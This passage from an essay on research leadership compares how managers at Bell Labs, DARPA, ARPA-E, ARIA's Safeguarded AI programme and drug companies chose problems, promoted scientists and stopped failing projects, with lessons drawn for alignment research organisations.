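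Davisson's research problems still came from the telephone business. He first studied the coated filaments that release electrons in a vacuum tube, then the unwanted electrons that came off other parts of the tube and made it unreliable. Hoddeson traces Davisson's most famous experiments partly to Arnold's wish to understand the physics behind a patent dispute with General Electric's Irving Langmuir. While studying how electrons came off nickel crystals, Davisson noticed strange patterns. In 1927 he and Lester Germer showed that electrons can behave like waves, though they had not realised at first that their experiments had anything to do with quantum mechanics. The discovery won Davisson a share of the 1937 Nobel Prize in Physics.

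It is unclear how freely Davisson could choose his problems. Kelly describes him as working in a pattern of his own choosing, but *What Made Bell Labs Great* reports that he had to persuade management to let him study electron waves, because the laboratory had no policy of letting researchers choose their topics. Both accounts could be true if his freedom was a personal arrangement that depended on managers such as Arnold.

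Davisson influenced the direction of research without a senior post. Anyone could come and talk to him, and research directors regularly placed new scientists with him for about a year. One of them was Shockley, who had been attracted to Bell Labs partly by Davisson's work. During the Second World War, almost all the researchers switched to development, but Davisson did not join the rush and had time to think about the physics of the magnetron, a tube used in radar.

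Davisson might have had more influence outside the laboratory if he had published more. Kelly attributes how little he published to modesty, high standards and limited energy. We also can't tell from this one career whether the scientists who became managers should have refused promotion too, since nobody knows what they would have discovered. Davisson's success does show that a laboratory can gain a great deal from letting a strong researcher refuse promotion.

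### Shockley competes with his own group

In 1945, Kelly reorganised physical research around solid-state physics. Shockley and the chemist Stanley Morgan jointly headed a group of physicists, chemists and metallurgists. Shockley led a subgroup on semiconductors that included Brattain and the theorist John Bardeen.

At first, Shockley led in much the way Kelly wanted. His own design for a semiconductor amplifier had failed, and he asked Bardeen to find out why. Bardeen suggested that electrons trapped at the surface were blocking the electric field. Riordan (2010), in *Resuscitating industrial research without monopoly money*, writes that the laboratory then encouraged Bardeen and Brattain to study the surface itself. More than a year later, that work led them to the first transistor, a semiconductor device that amplifies a signal, which they demonstrated in December 1947. Shockley had supplied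 the original problem, but Bardeen and Brattain solved it by taking a different approach from his design.

Shockley was unhappy that he had not taken part in the discovery of the first transistor. According to *The Break from Bell* (Hoddeson, 2002), Shockley had spent about a month thinking, at odd moments, about a different kind of transistor, and had hidden the idea from the group. He worked on it over the New Year holiday, at home and then in a Chicago hotel room. His design, which became known as the junction transistor, replaced the first transistor's delicate metal contacts with layers of semiconductor.

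Meanwhile, Kelly told Bardeen and Brattain to drop everything else and help write the patent applications, which left Shockley to continue the research without them. Shockley also told each of them that he could write a patent covering the whole invention himself, starting from his earlier idea. The company's lawyers found that another inventor had already patented that idea, so they based the application on Bardeen and Brattain's device.

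On 18 February 1948, another researcher demonstrated a transistor with contacts on opposite sides of a thin piece of germanium. Shockley realised that Bardeen would quickly see what this implied, and stood up to present his own design before Bardeen could think of it. Brattain was appalled that Shockley, the head of the group, had gone off to work alone.

Kelly gave the development of the first transistor to another manager, which may have given Shockley time to develop the junction transistor but did not prompt the idea. Shockley had worked out much of the design within weeks of the first transistor's demonstration, while the lawyers were still preparing the patents. *What Made Bell Labs Great* gives a kinder account, in which Shockley came up with the junction transistor because Kelly had left him free to look for something new, but the timing does not support it.

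Shockley used his position as a manager to keep Bardeen and Brattain away from his project. In the autumn of 1948, he moved them to offices on another floor and barred them from work on the junction transistor, which they saw as a continuation of their own research. He assigned them to study surface effects in the older type of transistor, which Hoddeson's account suggests he probably knew was a dead end. Bardeen could work only on problems that did not interest Shockley.

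Bardeen complained to Ralph Bown, the director of research, who did not want to interfere and assured him the difficulties would pass. Kelly did not step in either. Meanwhile, in August 1949, Buckley, then the laboratory's president, wrote to *The New York Times* that the one thing a director of research must never do "is to direct research". That principle protected researchers from their most senior managers, but here it also protected the middle manager who was restricting them.

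In early 1950, Bardeen stopped working on the problems Shockley had given him. James Fisk, a physicist and manager at the laboratory, approved Bardeen's return to an old interest, superconductivity, in which some materials lose all electrical resistance at very low temperatures. Few colleagues shared this interest, and Bown refused Bardeen's request for his own theory group.

That October, Bardeen told his friend Frederick Seitz that he wanted to return to a university, and Seitz persuaded the University of Illinois to make him an offer. In March 1951, Bardeen and Brattain told Fisk, who had become director of physical research, that they no longer wanted to report to Shockley. Within days, Fisk moved them into a group under Morgan and told Seitz that the problem was under control. But Illinois had promised Bardeen his own research programme, and he left later that year.

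The American Physical Society's *Bell Telephone Laboratories* records that Shockley left in 1955 to start a semiconductor company in California. Bardeen had also left by the time the three inventors of the transistor shared the 1956 Nobel Prize in Physics. He won a second Nobel Prize in 1972 for helping to explain superconductivity.

Shockley had good research taste. His junction transistor was sturdier than the first type and became the standard. But he assigned the group's problems while wanting the best ones for himself. Kelly avoided this conflict because he had stopped doing his own experiments. Research managers who stay hands-on know the details of the work, but they may also compete with the people they supervise. Shockley was an extreme case, and one group cannot show how common the problem is. Still, someone above the lead has to be willing to intervene, and Bardeen's managers took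 more than two years to do so.

### Hamming on vision and seniority

The mathematician Richard Hamming spent thirty years at Bell Labs and chose not to become a manager. In *You and Your Research*, the transcript of a March 1986 talk, Hamming (2008) nevertheless gives a reason why a scientist should sometimes become one. When he asked his boss, Hendrik Bode, why he had become a department head instead of remaining a good scientist, Bode replied that he had a vision of what mathematics at Bell Labs should be and could achieve it only by running the department.

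Hamming drew a general rule from this. Scientists should carry out their vision alone if they can, but if it is too big for that, they have to move towards management. The bigger the vision, "the farther in management you have to go".

Kelly and Davisson both fit the rule. Kelly wanted to replace vacuum tubes, which required physicists, chemists, metallurgists and a decade of funding, and only someone who controlled hiring and budgets could bring them together. Davisson wanted to understand particular physical effects completely, and he could pursue that with a handful of people. Shockley is harder to place because he wanted both a large group and personal credit for the central invention.

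Hamming's rule depends on people judging their own vision correctly. He was advising individuals on how to get what they wanted, so the rule does not help a laboratory decide which of several ambitious people to promote.

Hamming also warned that seniority and fame can damage research. Successful scientists end up on committees that leave them no time to work. They also begin to feel that small problems are beneath them, although important results often grow from small beginnings. He recalled Brattain promising that the Nobel Prize would not change him, and said that within weeks Brattain could work only on great problems. He thought the same had happened to Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who had nothing of comparable size to do next. According to the essay on the laboratory's methods, Shannon achieved little with the unusual freedom Bell Labs gave him after his success.

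These warnings apply to famous researchers as well as managers, so avoiding promotion does not remove the danger. Hamming suggested changing fields, at least partly, about every seven years. He also noticed that colleagues who kept their office doors closed got more done in the short term, but ten years later did not quite know which problems were worth working on.

Davisson is a counterexample to Hamming's warning about fame. After his Nobel Prize, he continued to help colleagues with radar tubes and quartz crystals, and he had always kept his door open. Hamming based his advice on scientists he had known and did not follow a group of researchers over time, so his account helps explain how seniority might distort the choice of problems but does not show how often it does.

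### How far Bell Labs can serve as a model

Bell Labs' reputation for free research rests on a small part of what it did. A. Michael Noll, who worked there in the 1960s, describes it in *Memories* (2015) as primarily a development organisation. It had more than 14,000 employees in 1965, of whom about 6% worked in the formal research area. Other estimates range from 7% to 18%, depending on the year and on who counts as a researcher.

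Noll also rejects the story that the main site's architects designed its long corridors to make people meet. He recalls a policy that most researchers should do their own laboratory work and record their own data so that they would notice unexpected results. Decades earlier, assistants had done most of the work for Davisson, so Bell Labs had no single method for staying involved in experiments.

Noll admired the laboratory and wrote his history because William Baker, its long-serving head of research, had urged him to. But he also remembers its flaws. Department heads ranked all the researchers in a division against each other every year and tended to favour their own staff. Near the end of the budget year, some managers had suppliers send empty boxes so that they would not lose unspent money.

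The laboratory's freedom also depended on AT&T's monopoly. By Noll's figures, research cost only about 0.3% of the Bell System's revenue in the mid-1960s. According to Riordan, a few pennies of every dollar customers paid for long-distance calls supported research and development. Kelly could spend a decade on solid-state physics because AT&T would almost certainly still be running the telephone network when the results arrived. A company that might lose its customers within two years would have had good reason not to fund such long projects.

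Pierce thought Kelly may have expected too much research from companies without this kind of income. He also believed Kelly's system depended on unusually good leadership. Under weaker managers, research could drift from the company's purpose, and systems engineers could lose touch with both the laboratory and the telephone network.

Another difficulty is that people study Kelly's decisions because the transistor worked. A research director who supported an unproven field for ten years and got nothing probably wouldn't have a biographer, so we can't tell from the famous cases how often such bets succeed. The transistor would probably have appeared without Kelly. Two physicists in Paris independently built a similar device and filed for a patent in August 1948, and a group at Purdue University had come close. Kelly's choice may have brought the invention forward by only a year or two, though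 it gave Bell Labs the credit and a head start.

Bell Labs' failures receive less attention. Besides turning Jansky away from radio astronomy and losing Bardeen, it missed the integrated circuit, which puts many transistors on one chip. Engineers at Texas Instruments and at Fairchild Semiconductor, a company founded by some of Shockley's former colleagues, invented it at the end of the 1950s. Managers were not responsible for every missed opportunity. A 1956 legal settlement with the US government kept the company out of the computer business, and Californian start-ups could offer scientists a chance to become rich.

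Events after the government broke up AT&T's monopoly in 1984 suggest that the choice of problems depended on the company's market as well as on the managers themselves. In a study for the National Science Foundation, Noll found that funding and staff numbers had held up well in the first few years. The head of research, the Nobel Prize-winning physicist Arno Penzias, tried to preserve the old approach, but in 1990 he reorganised the laboratory to serve the company's short-term needs. The physicist Robert Dynes, who left for a university, said that good research had once been enough, but that the important test was now its relevance to the business. Penzias was as distinguished a scientist as anyone who had run research at Bell Labs, but in a competitive market he could no longer give researchers the time that Kelly had given them.

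## What happens when researchers become DARPA programme managers?

The US defence agency DARPA recruits scientists and engineers as full-time programme managers. Most leave after three to five years, often for the kind of institution they came from, so their technical judgement has far less time to become outdated than Mervin Kelly's had at Bell Labs. But they may also leave before they find out which of their choices were good.

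The US government founded DARPA in 1958, after the Soviet Union surprised it by launching the first artificial satellite. DARPA has no laboratories and pays universities and companies to do its research. Fuchs's *Rethinking the Role of the State in Technology Development*, first published in 2010, describes it as having little more than a hundred staff and a budget of about $3 billion.

### From recruitment to departure

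Programme managers typically arrive with a particular technology they want to develop. *NSF and DARPA as Models for Research Funding* (Piore, Colatat and Reynolds, 2015) describes their personal commitment to it as close to obsession. DARPA can hire outside the usual civil service rules and pay more than other government agencies, though often less than a company would.

Cheney and Van Atta, in *DARPA's Process for Creating New Programs*, describe one example of recruitment. Gunnar Carlsson, a mathematician at Stanford, thought that topology, the study of properties that survive when a shape is stretched or bent, could reveal patterns in large data sets. Benjamin Mann, who had known Carlsson in graduate school, was working at the National Science Foundation. He invited Carlsson to give a lecture and arranged for Douglas Cochran, a programme manager at DARPA, to attend. Cochran liked the idea,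 found some money for Carlsson, and used the prospect of a larger programme to attract Mann to DARPA. By the time Mann met Tony Tether, then DARPA's director, he had a fairly complete proposal. Tether made every hiring decision himself and often sent candidates away with more questions to answer.

New managers often spend a year or more reading, visiting researchers and holding meetings where people argue about possible approaches. Military officers based at DARPA tell them what the armed forces need. The managers then pitch a programme to the head of their office and the agency's director, using a list of questions that George Heilmeier drew up as director in the 1970s. They explain in plain language what they are trying to do, how people do it today, what is new in their approach, who would care if it worked, what the risks, cost and timetable are, and what tests along the way would show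 progress.

Before committing to a full programme, DARPA often pays for a small study called a seedling. Carlsson's seedling found patterns in a data set that existing methods had missed, and Tether approved several years of funding.

Once they have approval, managers publish a call for proposals. They ask experts to review the proposals but make the final choice themselves. The winners sign contracts with performance targets, which DARPA often sets so high that nobody is likely to meet them. According to Piore and colleagues, this is deliberate. When a team misses a target, the manager, the researchers and auditors with technical expertise discuss what got in the way and whether the target made sense. Some teams must report every three months, which researchers doing basic science find hard because they may have nothing new to report.

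Managers can also cancel a contract if the approach fails or a rival team does better. According to Piore and colleagues, DARPA more often changes a struggling project's goals than ends it, and for this reason refuses to estimate a success rate. Changing the goals can be a sensible response to what a team has learned, but it makes it hard to tell whether managers are good at stopping bad projects. When DARPA does cut funding, doctoral students can lose support mid-thesis. Several MIT researchers told Piore and colleagues that they had since avoided depending too much on any one agency.

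Mann left in 2010 and became a vice president at Ayasdi, a data analysis company that Carlsson and his students had founded. Other managers return to universities, go back to the military or join the consulting firms that work for DARPA.

No study has measured programme managers' research taste before and after their term, so the idea that a short term keeps it fresh is an inference. It is plausible, since a manager who was doing research three years ago probably still knows which methods work and which results to distrust. But in a fast-moving field, even three years may be too long. Cheney and Van Atta found that some managers stay longer than five years or return for several terms over decades.

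Short terms don't remove old ideas from the agency either. Long-time DARPA consultants train new managers and advise them on their programmes. Piore and colleagues therefore conclude that much of the agency's famous flexibility is illusory. The consultants may save a new manager from repeating an old mistake, or talk them out of something that failed years ago but would work now.

### Finding a direction in other people's ideas

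Fuchs studied how managers in DARPA's Microsystems Technology Office influenced research between 1992 and 2008. She followed four technologies that might help computer chips keep improving, and conducted about fifty interviews with managers, academics and people in industry. She also attended conferences, watched a DARPA-funded team at work for three hours, and used publication and patent records to see who had worked with whom.

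One manager told her how a programme on silicon-germanium, a material for faster chips, began. Jason Woo of the University of California, Los Angeles, showed him a graph with two data points, suggesting that adding germanium changed silicon's electrical properties in a predictable way. "Two dots don't make a program," the manager replied, and asked for a third. Woo faxed it the next day and received a small grant. The manager also phoned Bernard Meyerson at IBM, who turned out to be studying the same effect, and gave IBM about $2 million. Eugene Fitzgerald, who founded the company AmberWave, had also shown the manager related work.

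The manager may have been the only person who knew what all three were doing. Leading scientists often guard their early results, but DARPA required the researchers it funded to present their work to each other at workshops. DARPA's funding also gave their ideas credibility. The manager recalled that it helped justify IBM's decision to spend its own money, and a professor told Fuchs that NSF funding usually came after DARPA's.

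Fuchs identifies five things that managers did in this period: they looked for promising directions, funded separate researchers working on a common theme, brought those researchers together, gave new directions credibility, and left it to others to pay for the technology in the long run. None of this required managers to have the original idea. Researchers mostly told Fuchs that the ideas were their own, while a former office director said everything depended on a manager with passion and vision. Both accounts can be true if a manager's main talent is noticing that several people's results suggest the same direction. That is a form of research taste, but it differs from the taste needed to design an experiment.

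Managers also hedged against their own bad guesses by funding rival approaches. One of them funded six teams because he did not know which technology would win. He told Fuchs that if four teams all failed, "maybe you left the wrong two out". If each approach had, for illustration, an independent 20% chance of working, at least one of four teams would succeed 59% of the time, and at least one of six 74% of the time. The real gain is probably smaller, because rival approaches can fail for the same reason.

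### What changed under Tether

Tether ran DARPA from 2001 to 2009 and wanted its research to reach the military sooner. The agency's budget stayed about the same, but the share going to university researchers fell by nearly half. Teams now had to pass reviews, typically after six to nine months, or lose their funding. Many calls for proposals also barred universities and start-ups from leading a team, so they had to join one led by an established company.

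A programme on using light to carry data inside computer chips shows the effect. Teams had nine months to build and demonstrate working devices, then two years to design networks connecting them. Hewlett-Packard, IBM and Sun Microsystems led teams, and the only university group with its own team was from MIT.

Fuchs found that managers still did the same five things under Tether, but for different people. In the 1990s, the workshops had brought together academic stars and researchers from companies such as IBM. Now they brought together competing companies with their academic and start-up partners. Fuchs argues that this helped an industry that was split among many specialised firms to agree on long-term plans. One professor who had attended a workshop complained angrily that the companies were all telling each other their plans and doing the same thing.

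Tether's changes show that managers can keep their methods and still end up with different research when someone above them changes who can take part and how soon teams must show results. A team with nine months to produce a working device will avoid questions that might take three years to answer, however good its manager's taste in research.

Fuchs's study is better evidence of how managers worked than of how well they chose. It covers one office and four technologies that DARPA had already decided to support, two of which had reached commercial chip production. A comparison with similar technologies that DARPA turned down would have been useful. People who received money may also remember it as more important than it was.

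### Where the ideas for programmes came from

Only some of the nine cases that Cheney and Van Atta studied fit the popular picture of a programme manager who invents a programme and pushes it through. Geoffrey Ling, an army doctor, comes close. He saw many people with limb injuries while serving in Afghanistan, and later started a programme to build better artificial arms. But Tether strongly encouraged the work, and it drew on earlier DARPA research into controlling devices with brain signals.

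David Gunning, by contrast, did not help devise the programme on software assistants that he managed from 2003 to 2008. Tether and Ron Brachman, the head of the relevant office, had devised it, and DARPA hired Gunning after researchers had sent in their proposals. The research institute SRI later used the programme's technology to develop Siri, the voice assistant that Apple bought.

DARPA's staff recognised that building a stealth aircraft, which is hard to detect by radar, was a good problem, but they nearly left out the company that solved it. A Pentagon official suggested the idea in 1974, and DARPA had programme manager Ken Perko ask aircraft companies how they would build one. Most offered small improvements. DARPA did not ask Lockheed, because it did not think of Lockheed as a maker of this type of aircraft, but Lockheed heard about the project and asked to take part without pay. It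 went on to win the contract and build the prototype.

Cheney and Van Atta conclude that DARPA has no single way of creating programmes. Managers usually have more freedom in the offices closest to basic science, while ideas for large military systems more often come from above. The cases are not a random sample, since the study favoured programmes with plenty of available information, and most cases relied on one interview. Still, they show that a programme's success is weak evidence of its manager's ability to choose problems, because somebody else may have chosen the problem.

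### Is the manager's freedom the reason for DARPA's success?

NSF usually asks a panel of experts to rank proposals and then funds them from the top down until the money runs out. Piore and colleagues compared NSF with DARPA by interviewing 22 MIT academics and current and former officials. The academics found working with DARPA exciting and said its meetings had sometimes changed the course of their research. They found NSF dull but dependable. Many said NSF put so much weight on feasibility that they had to do much of the research before asking for money to do it.

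NSF's managers have more freedom than the academics realised. They can fund a proposal that the panel ranked too low if they write a justification and their supervisor agrees. About half of them are researchers on contracts of one to three years. Short terms and recent research experience are therefore not enough to make an agency take risks. Piore and colleagues think NSF's caution comes largely from its mission of keeping existing academic fields healthy. One academic who had served on its panels said that he and his colleagues could have picked out risky, original research if NSF had asked them to.

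Piore and colleagues also compared the patents and new companies that came out of research at MIT between 1997 and 2008.

| Research at MIT, 1997–2008 | DARPA | NSF |
|---|---|---|
| Number of awards | 519 | 2,988 |
| Total funding | $1,090 million | $1,671 million |
| Awards that led to a patent | 12.9% | 3.0% |
| Funding per patent | $7.1 million | $6.5 million |
| Start-ups supported | 20 | 20 |
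| Funding per start-up | $54.5 million | $83.6 million |

DARPA did not do better than every other agency on patents per dollar, although according to the paper it did so on all its measures. The average DARPA award was about $2.1 million, nearly four times the average NSF award, so it is no surprise that more DARPA awards led to a patent. DARPA does look better at producing start-ups, but 20 companies from each agency is a small number to judge by, and NSF was not set up to create companies.

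The DARPA model is also hard to judge for deeper reasons. *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2019) identifies its key elements as administrative flexibility and programme directors' authority to design programmes, choose projects and manage them actively. An agency that copies the model adopts all of these together, so its overall results can't show which ones matter. DARPA also refused to give Piore and colleagues the data they needed to follow its projects systematically. The agency argues that its purpose is to help the armed forces, which patents and citations do not measure. The best-known history of its projects mostly covers famous ones, and nobody can know what the same money would have achieved elsewhere.

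### When managers overrule the reviewers

ARPA-E, an agency in the US Department of Energy, is modelled on DARPA. Its managers, called programme directors, choose which projects to recommend for funding, and the agency's head nearly always agrees. Outside experts also score every proposal. *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024) uses these scores to compare the projects the directors chose with those the reviewers would have chosen.

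Goldstein and Kearney examined 1,216 proposals from 2009 to 2015, of which ARPA-E selected 31%. If a director had funded nine projects in a programme, they checked whether those nine had the highest average reviewer scores. Of 165 completed projects, 55% had scored too low to be funded on scores alone. Random selection would have brought that figure close to 69%, so directors did not ignore the reviewers entirely.

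Directors tended to favour proposals that had at least one enthusiastic reviewer. Suppose one proposal receives 3.5 out of 5 from all three reviewers, and another receives 5, 3.5 and 2. Both average 3.5, but the estimates imply that a director was about 20 percentage points more likely to choose the second. The effect of disagreement among reviewers was no longer statistically significant when Goldstein and Kearney left out proposals with fewer than three reviews, but the preference for a high top score became stronger. A low score from one reviewer did not seem to put directors off. Directors paid attention to the scores for scientific merit and likely impact, but little or none to those for the team's qualifications.

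Goldstein and Kearney found that projects the directors funded despite low scores did as well on average as the other funded projects, measured by publications, patents and signs of commercial progress, such as private investment or the founding of a company. If the reviewers' scores were a good guide and the directors had picked low-scoring projects at random, those projects should have done worse. So either the scores were a poor guide to which projects would do well, or the directors could tell which low-scoring projects were better than their scores suggested.

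The study cannot show that directors choose better than reviewers, because nobody carried out the high-scoring proposals that the directors rejected. It also followed projects for only a few years, and an agency trying to transform energy technology may wait decades for its biggest successes. Still, the directors took on more disputed ideas without an obvious loss in early results. An alignment organisation could run a similar comparison with little effort by asking several researchers to score each proposal before the lead decides, and keeping the scores.

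### Favouritism or inside knowledge?

Managers who come from research often know the people asking them for money. In a preliminary paper, *DARPA's Role in Financing Innovation*, Ebrahimi, Musacchio and Nandy (2025) studied what happened when DARPA managers funded places where they had once worked or studied. They obtained payment records for 2012 to 2019 through freedom of information requests and matched these to managers' careers. For example, Matt Turek worked at the company Kitware for ten years before joining DARPA in 2017 or soon after. In 2018, Kitware received funding for a project he managed.

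Organisations with such a connection received an average of $16 million to $20 million each, depending on the sample, compared with $3 million to $5 million for the rest. The obvious worry is that managers may favour these organisations to help old friends, to please a future employer, or because they overrate the approach they were trained in. But managers may also know things they couldn't learn from a proposal. Someone who has spent ten years at a company knows which of its teams finish what they start and which impressive results were hard to repeat.

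Ebrahimi and colleagues favour the second explanation. Three years after funding began, connected organisations had produced more patents in relevant fields, and other patents cited theirs more often. The difference was about as large after the researchers accounted for each organisation's earlier patents, citations and DARPA funding, so managers were probably doing more than picking organisations with good records. The same organisations did not do unusually well on projects run by managers who had no connection to them. The advantage was greatest for private companies, which tend to be smaller and newer than other recipients, and which outsiders presumably know less about.

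These results make pure favouritism unlikely, but the average could still hide some. For example, if a manager funds two teams at a former employer, and one produces ten patents and the other produces one, the average of 5.5 looks good. But the second grant was a mistake if the manager rejected a team elsewhere that would have produced four. To detect this, researchers would need to compare the weakest connected projects that managers approved with the best unconnected ones they rejected. Connected organisations also received much more money, which can lead to more patents, and managers may design programmes around what their old colleagues do well.

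Mann supported the work of someone he knew from graduate school, and later joined that person's company. In cases like this, it can be hard for outsiders to separate the two explanations. The seedling did provide some independent evidence, since it produced impressive results before DARPA committed to the larger programme. Alignment research is a small field, so its leads will often know the people whose work they fund or approve. If the DARPA findings carry over, barring leads from backing former colleagues would waste useful knowledge, but small trials and a second opinion would make it harder to mistake loyalty for judgement.

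### Safeguarded AI: the model applied to AI safety

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has used a version of the DARPA model to fund AI safety work. Its programme directors normally serve for three years, which can be extended by two. Kathleen Fisher, its chief executive, previously ran a programme at DARPA. In ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026), she calls a fixed term "an invitation to be bold".

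David Dalrymple, a software engineer known as davidad, was the first director of ARIA's £59 million *Safeguarded AI* programme. Like many DARPA managers, he built the programme around his own idea, that mathematics could provide guarantees about what an AI system will do. An older ARIA team page describes his aim as using general-purpose AI to build specialised systems for high-risk settings.

For example, people might use an AI system to design software that balances an electricity grid. With help from AI, they first write a mathematical model of the grid and a precise statement of what must not happen, such as the probability of a blackout exceeding a set limit. The AI then has to supply the software and a proof that the software meets this requirement. A small, trusted program checks the proof, and the software runs only if the proof is valid. This lets people use the software without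 trusting the AI, as long as they trust the grid model and the safety requirement.

The original plan, published in early 2024, was even more ambitious. Dalrymple hoped successful demonstrations would persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only through "gatekeepers" of this kind. The programme would pay for mathematical tools, AI systems specially trained to use them, and trials in areas such as energy and medicine supply.

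In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), Dalrymple explained why he had cancelled the part of the programme that would train special AI systems. New general-purpose models had repeatedly exceeded his expectations, and he now expected many of the abilities he needed to arrive without ARIA's help. Shortly before applications for the next phase closed, he told two colleagues that he would probably choose none of them. ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple said he had not thought of stopping so late, but he quickly agreed, as did the agency's chief executive at the time.

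Dalrymple had the authority to end the selection and already doubted that the work was worth funding, but he needed someone else to point out that he could stop immediately. People who design a programme may struggle to see their own timetable as optional. A colleague senior enough to ask a blunt question can help, much as Estill Green helped Kelly reconsider at Bell Labs.

ARIA then dropped a planned round of trials in physical systems and shifted the focus to cybersecurity, but let existing projects finish. It said AI had advanced so quickly that it no longer expected developers to keep high-risk systems from becoming openly available. Dalrymple became a technical adviser after almost three years as director, and Nora Ammann took over. She had worked on the programme since before it began, and had founded and led a research organisation now called Principles of Intelligence.

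Ammann's revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, moves the £18 million meant for training AI systems into the mathematical tools. Another reason she gives for the change is that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims mainly to make society more resilient, starting with software that is hard to break into. An earlier DARPA programme showed that such software could withstand determined attacks, but writing the proofs took a lot of human effort, which AI may now greatly reduce.

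ARIA presents the change of director as an example of its fixed terms in practice. The change does not clearly show whether a newcomer brings fresh judgement, because Ammann had helped to run the programme all along and Dalrymple had already begun to change its direction. Ammann's experience made the handover smooth, but it may also mean that she shares some of Dalrymple's assumptions.

The programme's goal changed along with its tasks. Dalrymple had wanted to influence how the world deploys powerful AI, whereas verified software can protect a power station even if nobody adopts a gatekeeper. Many people would call the original goal alignment research and the new one security research that uses AI. The two remain connected, because Ammann lists the reliability of the AI systems doing the work among the programme's open questions.

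Dalrymple's forecast about AI's abilities was at least reasonable. The revised plan cites a test in which the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line set of biology software, a job that might take a human engineer two to 17 weeks. It is much harder to judge whether the money will do more good in tools and cybersecurity. The programme is due to end in late 2027, and Ammann expects other people to build its most important applications after that. She and Dalrymple may therefore have moved on by the time anyone can tell whether they chose well.

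## What does drug research show about who gets promoted and who stops failing projects?

Drug companies leave better records of their research decisions than most organisations do. Patents show what a scientist worked on, career histories show when that scientist was promoted, and public registers show which drugs a company tested on people and which it abandoned. These records suggest that narrow specialists are promoted quickly as scientists but more slowly once they are managers, and that companies keep weak projects going longer when the person deciding has something to lose by stopping.

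### Specialists rise fast, then slow down

Chattopadhyay, Won and Bidwell (2026), in *Dynamic Demands Versus Durable Skills*, followed 945 inventors at large drug companies. They began with everyone who applied for a patent between 2000 and 2004 while working at one of the twenty drug companies with the most inventions. They then looked for these people on LinkedIn and traced the careers of those with full profiles and at least two patent applications up to 2021.

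The researchers arranged job titles on a ladder of eleven ranks, from scientist to chief executive. To find out where management begins, they had a language model sort the duties in 252 job advertisements into scientific and managerial. The share of managerial duties jumped at the fourth rank, which includes associate directors. They found no purely scientific posts above that rank, so scientists who wanted to keep rising had to manage. About half of them became managers at some point in a 30-year career.

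The patent office assigns each invention to a class, such as organic chemistry. Chattopadhyay and colleagues measured how specialised a person was by taking the share of that person's applications in each class, squaring the shares and adding them up:

specialisation = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Someone with ten applications in a single class scores 1. Someone with eight in one class and two in another scores 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and someone with two in each of five classes scores 0.2.

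Among scientists, an increase of one standard deviation (0.21) was associated with a promotion rate about 14% higher and a rate of entry into management about 24% higher. Among people who were already managers, the same increase was associated with a promotion rate 6.5% lower, and this change of direction is the important result. The size of the managers' figure is hard to compare with the other two because it comes from a different kind of statistical model, which tries to correct for the fact that only some scientists become managers.

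Early choices also seem to have lasting effects. Greater specialisation just before entering management predicted slower promotion. Broadening afterwards made no clear difference, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a benefit. Managers still applied for patents at least as often as scientists, so they had the opportunity to broaden.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues think specialists do well as scientists because they produce more, and patent counts partly support this. Managers have to coordinate people from different fields, which may be easier for someone who has worked in several. Inventors with broader experience had also worked with people from more fields, and managers with more varied collaborators rose faster. If this is right, the companies were promoting people for a quality that would later hold them back, which is a form of the Peter Principle.

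However, promotion rates do not measure research quality. The study had no data on how well anyone managed, and nobody checked whether the broader managers chose better drugs to develop. Senior executives may promote broader scientists because they believe breadth makes a good manager. That belief was common in an experiment in the same paper. A hundred people with graduate degrees chose between two imaginary candidates, one who had worked on a single area of cancer and one who had worked on several. For a senior scientist's job, 56% chose the broader candidate, which could be chance. The figure rose to 67% for associate director and 76% for director. Real companies had tended to favour specialists for that first management job.

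The measure of breadth is also crude. A chemist who moves from cancer drugs to diabetes drugs may stay in the same patent class, and so count as a specialist despite having learned about a new disease. Nobody assigned scientists to narrow or broad work at random, so those who chose broad work may have differed in other ways.

An alignment organisation that promotes people for a series of papers on one method could have a similar problem. Its leads would know that method very well but would have to judge proposals that use other methods. The drug data give a tentative reason to let promising researchers try a second line of work before promotion, while they still have time to learn it properly.

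### What managers can learn from a drug trial

Decisions to stop projects are better evidence of research judgement than promotions are. They are easier to study in drug development than in most research, because every drug must pass through the same stages. In Phase 1, researchers test whether the drug is safe in a small group of people. In Phase 2, they look for the right dose and signs that the drug works in patients, and in Phase 3 they test it on a much larger group. A regulator then reviews the results.

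*Firm Boundaries and Incentives* (Da Rin, Larson and Testoni, 2025) cites an analysis of 9,704 projects from 2011 to 2020 that shows what share get through each stage. The last column applies those rates to an imaginary group of 100 drugs.

| Stage | Share that pass | Drugs left from 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 52% | 52 |
| Phase 2 | 29% | 15 |
| Phase 3 | 58% | 9 |
| Review | 91% | 8 |

By one estimate, clinical trials cost an average of $30 million in Phase 1, $70 million in Phase 2, and another $310 million in Phase 3. A manager who stops a hopeless drug after Phase 2 therefore saves far more than the company has already spent on its trials.

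Drug companies must write down in advance what a trial will measure, and outsiders check the outcome. Few alignment projects have anything like this. A team that builds a detector for hidden information usually decides for itself what counts as success, and may change the criteria halfway through.

But even drug trials often produce results that reasonable people can read differently, and a badly prepared trial may not answer the question at all. Pfizer reviewed its own Phase 2 failures and found that in many programmes the team could not tell why a drug had not worked. A better drug could still succeed if the first one had failed to act on its target in the body, but not if the target had nothing to do with the disease. Research leads face the same difficulty when an experiment fails and nobody knows whether the idea or the code was at fault.

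Managers also get lopsided feedback, because a later trial will probably show them if they continued with a bad drug, but they may never find out if they stopped a good one.

### Why weak projects continue

Many companies have tried to find and stop weak drugs earlier, a strategy known as "quick-kill". Peck, Lendrem and colleagues (2015) observe in *Why is it hard to terminate failing projects in pharmaceutical R&D?* that when a company finally ends a weak project, people put it down to the high risk of drug development, and the team "may be praised for their perseverance". The Medicine Maker, introducing an interview with Lendrem, noted that companies sometimes apply to start human trials despite unpromising data.

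The high failure rate helps hide poor decisions. A manager who sends ten ordinary drugs into Phase 2 can expect about three to pass, and a manager whose ten include three that were hopeless from the start can expect about two. Nobody could tell the two managers apart by their results, at least until they had made many more decisions.

The commentary by Peck and colleagues draws on industry experience and does not measure how often any of this happens. Three larger studies test particular explanations: having no other project to turn to, being paid for progress, and feeling responsible for past decisions.

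### When there is only one project

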